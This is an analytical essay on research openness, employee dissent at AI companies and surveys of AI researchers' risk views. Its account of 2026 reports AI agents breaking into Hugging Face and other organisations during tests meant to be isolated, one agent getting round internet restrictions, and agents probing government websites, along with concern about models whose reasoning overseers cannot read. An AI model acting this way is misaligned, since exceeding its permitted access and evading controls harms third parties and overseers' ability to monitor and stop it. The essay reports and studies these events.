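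One way to judge whether publishing research is safe is to compare what attackers and defenders could do with the publication and without it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state agency with its own AI experts may not need the paper, and a prankster who can't program may be unable to use it, but a small spam company could gain a lot. The effect also depends on what researchers publish. New ideas mostly help highly skilled groups, working code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

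Defenders gain from publication if they wouldn't otherwise have known about the problem, if a remedy exists, and if it can spread easily. Software flaws meet these conditions well, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and computers download it automatically. Nuclear engineering is at the opposite extreme, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

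In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing the flaw would have been fairly normal in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but running it on ordinary calls would be expensive and intrusive, and it would sometimes be wrong. Attackers can also run a public detector on their own fakes and discard the ones it catches. In tests of Grover,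 a model that writes fake news articles, the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many similar ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing research would aid misuse more than it would help prevent it. They consider only deliberate misuse, so a paper that aids misuse on balance could still deserve publication for its other benefits. They also concede that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them accountable for it.

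### The case for publishing anyway

Grover's creators at the University of Washington had released their model to help defenders, arguing that malicious groups could easily build their own and that defenders needed a realistic example to study. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, saying that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them. The second argument is better, but it holds only if defenders make more use of the access than attackers do.

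Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, noted that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. A month makes sense when a company can use it to write a fix, but it is less clear how long society needs to get used to convincing fake text, or whether a longer delay would help.

Researchers also argue that holding back is pointless because another group will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This principle is reasonable, but a laboratory that follows it alone may achieve nothing. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know how soon other laboratories would have similar systems, and afterwards it could learn little about how far attempts to copy the model had got. To withhold dangerous results together, laboratories would have to tell each other about them before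 publication, when their commercial reasons for secrecy are strongest.

Shevlane and Dafoe's case against the software analogy is convincing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2. Two students could repeat the work, so withholding it could delay others by only a few months. The argument for withholding is stronger for current frontier models. Hardly anyone can afford to train one, so withholding the weights keeps the model from many more people, as long as nobody steals them or gives away an equally capable model.

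### Company rules and open weights

University researchers still routinely share code and models, and their colleagues expect them to, according to *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation on attempts to change this practice. But companies now produce nearly all notable models, so their rules on sharing matter more than academics' habits.

In 2018 industry researchers signed the boycott pledge alongside academics, according to The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018). Google DeepMind has since tightened its internal vetting of papers and held back some work on generative AI that competitors could use, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025.

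Most frontier labs also keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. Sometimes they give only selected organisations access at first. Keeping the weights lets a company watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw a model, which it can't do once people have downloaded them. It also lets the company charge for every use. Clark, by then at Anthropic, complained in 2023 that the future was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups experimented with systems they were afraid to release (quoted in Willison, *Jack Clark, on MusicML*).

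Other companies, including several in China, continue to publish weights. OpenAI itself released open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell them. The maker of an open-weight model may still withhold the training data and code, so the model isn't necessarily open in the older sense. A student can run and alter it but may be unable to reproduce it.

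Open-weight releases also weaken the safety argument for keeping other models secret. If people can already download a model that can do something dangerous, withholding a weaker one adds little safety. The argument is strongest for models well ahead of anything people can download, and these are usually also the most profitable to withhold.

### Telling safety from profit

A company often has both safety and competitive reasons for secrecy. Outsiders can't observe its motives, but they can check whether safety alone would justify the secrecy, partly by looking at what the company withholds. A company worried about misuse should hold back whatever helps attackers, such as weights or instructions for an attack, and publish what helps defenders, such as safety tests, known failures and ways to detect misuse. A company worried about competitors would be more likely to hide its training methods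 and any results that make its products look bad. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less for safety reasons, but also that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Outsiders can check whether a company that publishes less still shares that kind of research.

Another sign is whether the company gives up any income. If it says a capability is too dangerous to describe but sells it to the public, it needs to explain why selling it is safer than describing it. There may be a good explanation. For instance, the service may refuse harmful requests, while a user with the weights could remove the safeguards. That would justify keeping the weights private, but not hiding the results of safety tests.

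Outsiders can infer less about a company's motives from when it releases a model. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, it promised to discuss its strategy again after six months, and a company that sets no date for reconsidering deserves more suspicion. But a company might reasonably release a model once rivals have similar ones, either because secrecy no longer prevents misuse or because it no longer brings in money.

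The best check would be to let independent researchers examine the system. But companies normally choose these researchers themselves, and anyone who reports something embarrassing may fear losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. If the evidence for a claimed danger were too risky to publish, the board could still examine it, which would answer the EFF's complaint. The board would need the power to publish its conclusions over the company's objections, because otherwise outsiders would have to trust the board as well as the company.

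### A narrower norm than it seemed

Nearly all machine learning papers are still free to read, a norm that researchers defended in 2001 and 2018. They would probably revolt again if a major conference put its papers behind a subscription.

The wider expectation that researchers will share how their best systems work has weakened, mainly because the most capable systems now come from companies. The norm had some influence in companies too. Hinton and Ian Goodfellow, both then at Google, and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, signed the 2018 pledge, and their employers published a great deal. But companies were free to stop sharing their work, and increasingly did as research results became valuable products. There is less evidence that researchers as a whole came to believe in secrecy. Concern about misuse has changed some decisions, as it did with GPT-2, but commercial interest would have pushed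 companies toward secrecy anyway.

Researchers also have much less leverage over an AI company than they had over Kluwer. The publisher needed their unpaid work and gave them little they couldn't get elsewhere. A frontier lab pays its researchers extremely well and owns the computers they need, so anyone who refuses to work in secret gives up both.

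## Raising objections inside companies

A researcher who joins an AI company gives up some control over what to publish and whom to talk to. This usually causes no trouble, but it matters when the researcher thinks the company is about to do something dangerous, because the managers who hear the objection also control the researcher's pay and job.

### What a company job changes

University researchers can normally submit a paper without asking their employer, but company researchers usually need approval first. They also sign confidentiality agreements, so a researcher who finds an unpublished experiment worrying can't simply ask a friend at another lab about it. Product teams work towards launch dates, and a concern that would take a month to investigate may delay a launch by that long.

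Much of the pay comes as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which staff receive only after working for a set time. A hypothetical employee with a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years would give up $2.5 million by leaving after 18 months. Shares that staff already own may also lose value if their warnings hurt the company.

For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Those at universities and those at companies both gave freedom as a main reason for choosing where to work. One company researcher felt less pressure from corporate interests than from the constant need to publish and apply for grants at a university. All the company researchers still cared about publishing, and some said that getting approval slowed papers down but didn't stop them. They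 understood that employers allowed publishing partly to attract other researchers.

The interviewees' accounts show that company researchers had that academic freedom only for as long as the company wanted them to. One interviewee was returning to a university because the company had turned to outside clients and short-term projects. Another had belonged to a group of machine learning "superstars" that the company laid off. Most interviewees thought that hiring went in cycles and that many colleagues would eventually return to universities, which has not happened on any large scale. The twelve interviewees can't represent the field, because most were recommended by one another.

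### Ethics staff without authority

Some companies employ people specifically to raise objections. *Owning Ethics* (2019) calls them "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon the person responsible for a project "owns" it. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who had this role or had taken it on themselves, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California.

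Metcalf and colleagues argue that beliefs common in Silicon Valley hamper ethics owners. One such belief is that the industry hires the most capable people, who can therefore judge the harms of their own products. Others are that social problems have technical solutions and that the market rewards the best products. Ethics owners who want cooperation tend to adapt to these beliefs by offering checklists and software tools that don't get in anyone's way. A senior research manager said that if an ethics process was a roadblock and added no value, people wouldn't follow it, "because they don't have to".

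Such procedures can make a company seem safer than it is. Metcalf and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures but gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. Technology companies lacked even NASA's clear idea of which losses were intolerable.

Companies copy each other's responses to public scandals, but they rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so they can't learn from objections that succeeded privately at other companies. For the same reason, outsiders who count public disputes will underestimate how often managers listen to objections.

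Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* from 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Coworkers generally welcomed the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But the staff seldom had the authority to demand changes, so they depended on persuasion, and three features of company life made their work harder.

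- Launches: product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted ethics staff only after a model was trained and a launch was close.
- Metrics: companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to find evidence that leaving a product unchanged would lose more money than fixing it, and never saw any that was strong enough.
- Reorganisations: the same intern had three bosses in three months. Each reshuffle could destroy the personal relationships on which ethics staff relied.

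Some ethics staff adapted well. One avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. But this works only when the ethical choice also improves the product. Several participants described cases where the right answer was not to use AI at all.

Because the process depended on individuals, the risk also fell on them. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem appeared near a launch, and he saw nothing that would protect him. Participants said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

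Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people who couldn't talk may have had the worst experiences. A small minority of participants described a better system, in which every project began with a compulsory impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive ones, so anyone with an objection had a place to raise it.

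Safety researchers at frontier labs are in a stronger position than most of these ethics staff because many have skills the company also needs to build its models. This makes them harder to replace, but it doesn't give them the power to veto decisions.

### Objecting to a manager

Telling a manager is the least risky way to object. It usually has no bad consequences, and nobody outside the company hears about it. But the consequences can be serious if neither side gives way.

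In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed cited her departure as evidence of the risks they faced.

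The dispute began with publication approval. When a paper is about a technology the company sells, the manager who approves or blocks it also decides whether the company will publicly acknowledge a problem.

### Signing a petition

A petition spreads the risk of objecting, because an employer can easily dismiss one critic but not several thousand. The best-known example concerns Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Belfield (2020) recounts in *Activism by the AI Community* that Google's involvement became public in March 2018 and that 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it stopped bidding for a large military cloud computing contract.

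Employees made a clear demand that Google could meet without damaging its main business. Petitions elsewhere against work for US immigration and border agencies had less obvious results. The method is also exhausting. Later in 2018, two anonymous Google employees organising against a censored search engine for China complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", in which staff had to fight each new project separately.

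Researchers can use the same method on other institutions. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's links with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

### Warning the public

Disclosing company information is riskier than signing a petition because it may break a confidentiality agreement. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, several of them anonymously. Shortly before, the press had reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company then abandoned the practice.

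The signatories wanted AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. Without revealing a particular secret themselves, they complained that employees couldn't safely do so even with good reason, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks weren't yet illegal.

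### Resigning

A researcher who resigns can speak more freely but loses future pay, access to new information and influence inside the company. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left within about a week of each other in February 2026. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in early September drew far more attention.

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automatically make themselves more capable. He had spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huamani, 2026), but only four months at Anthropic. Anthropic staff must stay six months before any equity vests, so he left with none.

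In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes his warning more credible, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Zvi's *AI #195* says that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So his resignation is evidence that an informed insider found the race dangerous, but not that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

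Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, also backed him, saying he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The colleagues' support is especially notable because they had more to lose than Christiano and could keep objecting from inside the company.

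Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit by early October and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. For instance, US federal law protects an employee from retaliation for telling the authorities that a company has misled its investors. But training a model that might escape human control may not be illegal, so a researcher who reports it may not be protected.

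California has partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Those employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with the power to act. The largest developers must also give staff a way to report anonymously within the company.

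The Act covers employees who are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident may therefore have less protection than a colleague on the safety team. The Act also doesn't specifically protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts on social media, as Coxon did. In the European Union, whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an employee still generally needs to point to a breach.

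Even California's protection may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, circulated privately by Anthropic, that in his reading would override most of the leading AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state law. Unless a federal law of this kind included its own whistleblower protections, employees could end up with less protection than they have now.

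### The events of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, argued that METR wouldn't get enough access, while a vice president wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. METR ended up with a limited inquiry.

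On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training of new models. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

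That same summer, staff at the major AI companies signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 people backed it.

A few days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting in such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

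By 25 September OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause, which covered most training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed internal safety tests.

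On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The companies have since begun to give evaluators inside access. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, with exceptions such as the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research. According to Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. By November OpenAI had evaluators whom Zvi calls "somewhat embedded". It had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the autumn pause had delayed its new flagship only briefly.

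### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had worried about new designs for models that would reason less in writing and more in internal calculations that people can't read. Current models typically write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's staff had used these steps to work out what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack.

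Balesni had objected internally. He shared a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't inspect, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed the company's secrets first.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

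OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. OpenAI told Wang it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem.

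Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext. That is possible, but outsiders can't check because the relevant evidence is confidential. A company has a legitimate interest in finding out who leaked a valuable design. Even justified dismissals can frighten other staff, though. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable if staff don't know which conversations could get them fired.

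Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would also help companies more easily distinguish a leak from a legitimate safety discussion. The rules matter more now that outside evaluators work alongside staff in company offices, because evaluators can learn much less from employees who are afraid to speak.

### Does scarcity give researchers leverage?

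In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that individual AI researchers had a lot of power because they were in short supply. Belfield builds on this idea, arguing that workers have bargaining power when a disagreement would do their employer a lot of harm and do them little. AI companies struggle to replace skilled staff and can't run for long without them. Those that sell to consumers also fear bad publicity. Researchers' main disadvantages are that few belong to unions and many are bound by confidentiality agreements.

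Belfield didn't assume this would last. Universities were training more people, and nobody knew whether demand would grow as fast. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000 people. He also wondered whether a larger community, whose members hadn't spent years at the same small conferences, would still agree on enough to act together.

High demand has clearly given the most sought-after researchers leverage over their employers. Curi reports that pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting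 regulation, and the company has since backed bills in Illinois and California. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

These examples support Belfield, but not conclusively. Employees may exaggerate their own influence, and OpenAI says its policies mainly reflect how fast its technology is advancing. According to Curi's sources, executives were also responding to public hostility towards AI, and expected some regulation whatever they did. A company in that position might support a fairly mild bill even if all its researchers were indifferent.

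High pay also weakens some threats to leave, because researchers who quit may have to give up a large amount of equity. If they join an equally reckless rival, their departure hurts the original employer but leaves the overall danger about the same. An individual resignation may even make the employer more reckless, because the people who remain are less likely to object.

People listened to Coxon because he had seen the technology from inside and had given up money to leave Anthropic. His influence didn't depend much on being hard to replace, since the company could presumably manage without someone who had worked there for four months. His post on X had more than 115 million views within a day or so, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. This kind of influence will probably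 weaken with repetition, as resignations become less newsworthy.

The OpenAI dismissals also show that scarcity does not always protect researchers. All three researchers were well known in their field, and Balesni and Korbak had led a paper on monitoring AI reasoning whose co-authors included leaders from several labs. Scarcity seems to protect researchers who criticise company policy better than those the company suspects of mishandling its secrets. But a company can present many safety disputes as disputes about secrets, because the most worrying information is often confidential.

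Belfield also warned that researchers would lose power if companies moved from research to routine development, which depends less on rare skills. AI systems that can do research might have the same effect, because a threat by fifty researchers to stop work is less serious if the company can continue with its models and a few supervisors.

### Pressure from staff and pressure from events

The main cases suggest that staff pressure and accidents have different effects.

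| Company decision | Recent incident | Staff action |
|---|---|---|
| Google lets the Maven contract lapse, June 2018 | None comparable | Letter with 3,000 signatures |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Its agents break into Hugging Face | Calls for a slowdown over the same summer |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, August 2026 | Its models break into three organisations | Calls for a slowdown over the same summer |
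| Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Both sets of break-ins | Slowdown letter and Coxon's resignation |
| OpenAI pauses most work on its most capable models, September 2026 | Agents evade internet controls and probe government websites | Slowdown letter and Coxon's resignation |
| Brockman cancels a political donation, September 2026 | None directly related | Open criticism by researchers |

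Staff pressure alone seems to have changed contracts and political spending. These decisions can matter a great deal, but a company can reverse them without stopping its main work. Every known pause in training followed an incident, and the companies paused the kinds of work involved, which suggests that they were mainly reacting to the incidents. The international slowdown that the signatories wanted would be much broader.

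Staff may still have made the pauses longer or more likely. An executive who knows that hundreds of employees want a slowdown has less reason to treat an accident as a minor technical fault. Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak pressed for METR to have more access. METR's report then alarmed Coxon, who called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and his resignation helped put a slowdown on the agenda. An incident can therefore strengthen the case of staff who object, and they can make its implications harder for executives to ignore.

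The promise of embedded evaluators is the best candidate for a joint effect. It came only days after Coxon resigned, but also after months of incidents, and Amodei might have been planning it already. Hindustan Times reports that the executives endorsed a slower pace after Coxon resigned, but the order of events alone doesn't show that he caused it.

Anthropic had once gone further than promising evaluators by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing increasingly capable models. A new version of the policy without this pledge took effect in February 2026, eight days after Barrett's report on that month's resignations. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

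The argument for the change is serious. If one company pauses and an equally capable but less careful rival continues, the pause may do little for safety and could leave the more careful company with less influence. A promise that managers would abandon under pressure can also mislead the public. Anthropic paused some training in August, although it was no longer bound by the old pledge.

But the August pause covered only selected work for several weeks, and Anthropic chose the pause's terms. Under the old policy, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could ask managers to keep a written promise. That employee now also has to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its rivals to pause, which requires information about them that most researchers don't have. Competitors at the frontier are often close behind, so the exception could apply whenever a pause would hurt the company.

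The old pledge was also weak because Anthropic could rewrite it without the consent of its researchers or anyone outside the company. An embedded evaluator might notice inadequate safeguards, but neither the evaluator nor the White House accord can force the company to stop. For now, a researcher who wants a pause still has to persuade the executives it would hurt.

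## What researchers say about risk and responsibility

Researchers who resign or sign petitions are a small and unusual group. Two large surveys give a better idea of what their colleagues think about the dangers of AI, but the headline results seem to contradict each other. In one, the median researcher put a 10% probability on AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, the risk of such an outcome, as their main worry about AI.

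The results are compatible because one team asked for a probability and the other asked for a single greatest worry. Each team also makes some valid criticisms of the other's method.

### Two surveys of different people

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. The results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, because the project's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, gives the detailed figures.

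A team at University College London (UCL) ran the other survey in June and July 2024. They collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI categories on arXiv and emailed a random selection (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Their list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so it covered a wider community than AI Impacts' list did.

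| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Survey period | December 2024 | June–July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Responded or started | 2,052 (10.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Included in the analysis | 1,580 (8.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Payment | About $50 in the 2023 round | None |
| Main question on extreme risk | How likely is it? | What one thing worries you most? |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate of UCL's survey at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. The lower figure apparently counts only people whose answers UCL analysed, and the higher one everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts had a higher response rate on both measures, but about nine in ten of the researchers it invited still didn't respond.

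### A 10% chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

The median exaggerates this change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If 49% had, the median would have been below 10%, and quite possibly 5% again. The mean, which doesn't jump this way, rose by only about two points.

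Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%. In 2023 the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Half of the researchers gave a figure of at least 10%, but many gave one far above or below it, so it would be misleading to say that AI researchers believe the risk is 10%.

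Many researchers have both high hopes and serious fears about AI. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), 68% thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was more likely to have good effects than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

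Researchers agree much more about safety research than about how fast AI should advance. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. AI Impacts also asked respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

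Most researchers can easily support more safety research because they lose nothing by it, and some may get grants. If the pace slowed, they could lose jobs, funding or interesting work. The 34% who preferred a slower pace were also not responding to a specific policy, so they would not necessarily have signed the 2026 employee petition for an international slowdown.

### Why only 3% name extinction first

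The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team read the answers and assigned each one to up to three of 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

AI Impacts' question and UCL's could produce different figures from the same researchers without any of them contradicting themselves. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, everyone might put the chance of extinction at 10% and also think that AI is already spreading false information. If 97 of them worried more about the false information and three worried more about extinction, AI Impacts' question would produce a median of 10% and UCL's would produce a figure of 3%.

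AI Impacts' own survey also suggests that more researchers worry about misinformation than about AI escaping control. When respondents rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

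The combination is still strange. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, far more than most people would expect from misinformation. About a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents put the risk at 25% or higher. If the UCL respondents had similar beliefs, most of those who put the risk that high must have named something else as their main worry.

One possible explanation is that researchers think the danger is decades away, or that they can do nothing about it. Some may have had disempowerment in mind rather than death, and AI Impacts admits that it can't tell how much of the probability was for literal extinction. Others may not believe the number they gave.

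Professional habit may also play a part. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes how the field promised too much and its reputation suffered during the so-called AI winters. Academics became wary of speculation and preferred results they could demonstrate. Someone with this training might estimate the chance of extinction when asked but never raise the subject themselves. The same author has met colleagues who expect AI to soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

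Experts' worries don't closely match their risk estimates in other studies either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030, at 21.5%. They defined a catastrophe as mass casualties or losses of more than $100 billion. Yet only 21.6% listed this risk among their top three concerns, and more chose the concentration of power or disinformation.

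UCL's 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer under disempowerment described humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted with extinction. Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12% at most, and less if some answers fell into more than one category.

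That would be more than any single category in the UCL results. But it would be unfair to merge only these categories, since those about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) together made up nearly 25%. The 3% is accurate for people who explicitly mentioned catastrophe or extinction, but probably too low for people whose main worry is losing control of AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their results support this more strongly for what researchers worry about most than for what they believe. Asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

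### How the wording changes the answer

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently because of its wording. Grace and colleagues tested for framing effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of their questions, and some of the effects were very large.

In the 2024 survey, one group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another answered the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2042 for all tasks and in 2098 for all occupations. The dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues had found an even larger gap in 2023 and didn't know the cause.

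Researchers' forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. In 2023, some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, while others gave the probability for a fixed year. The first group's answers implied that machines would reach a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years.

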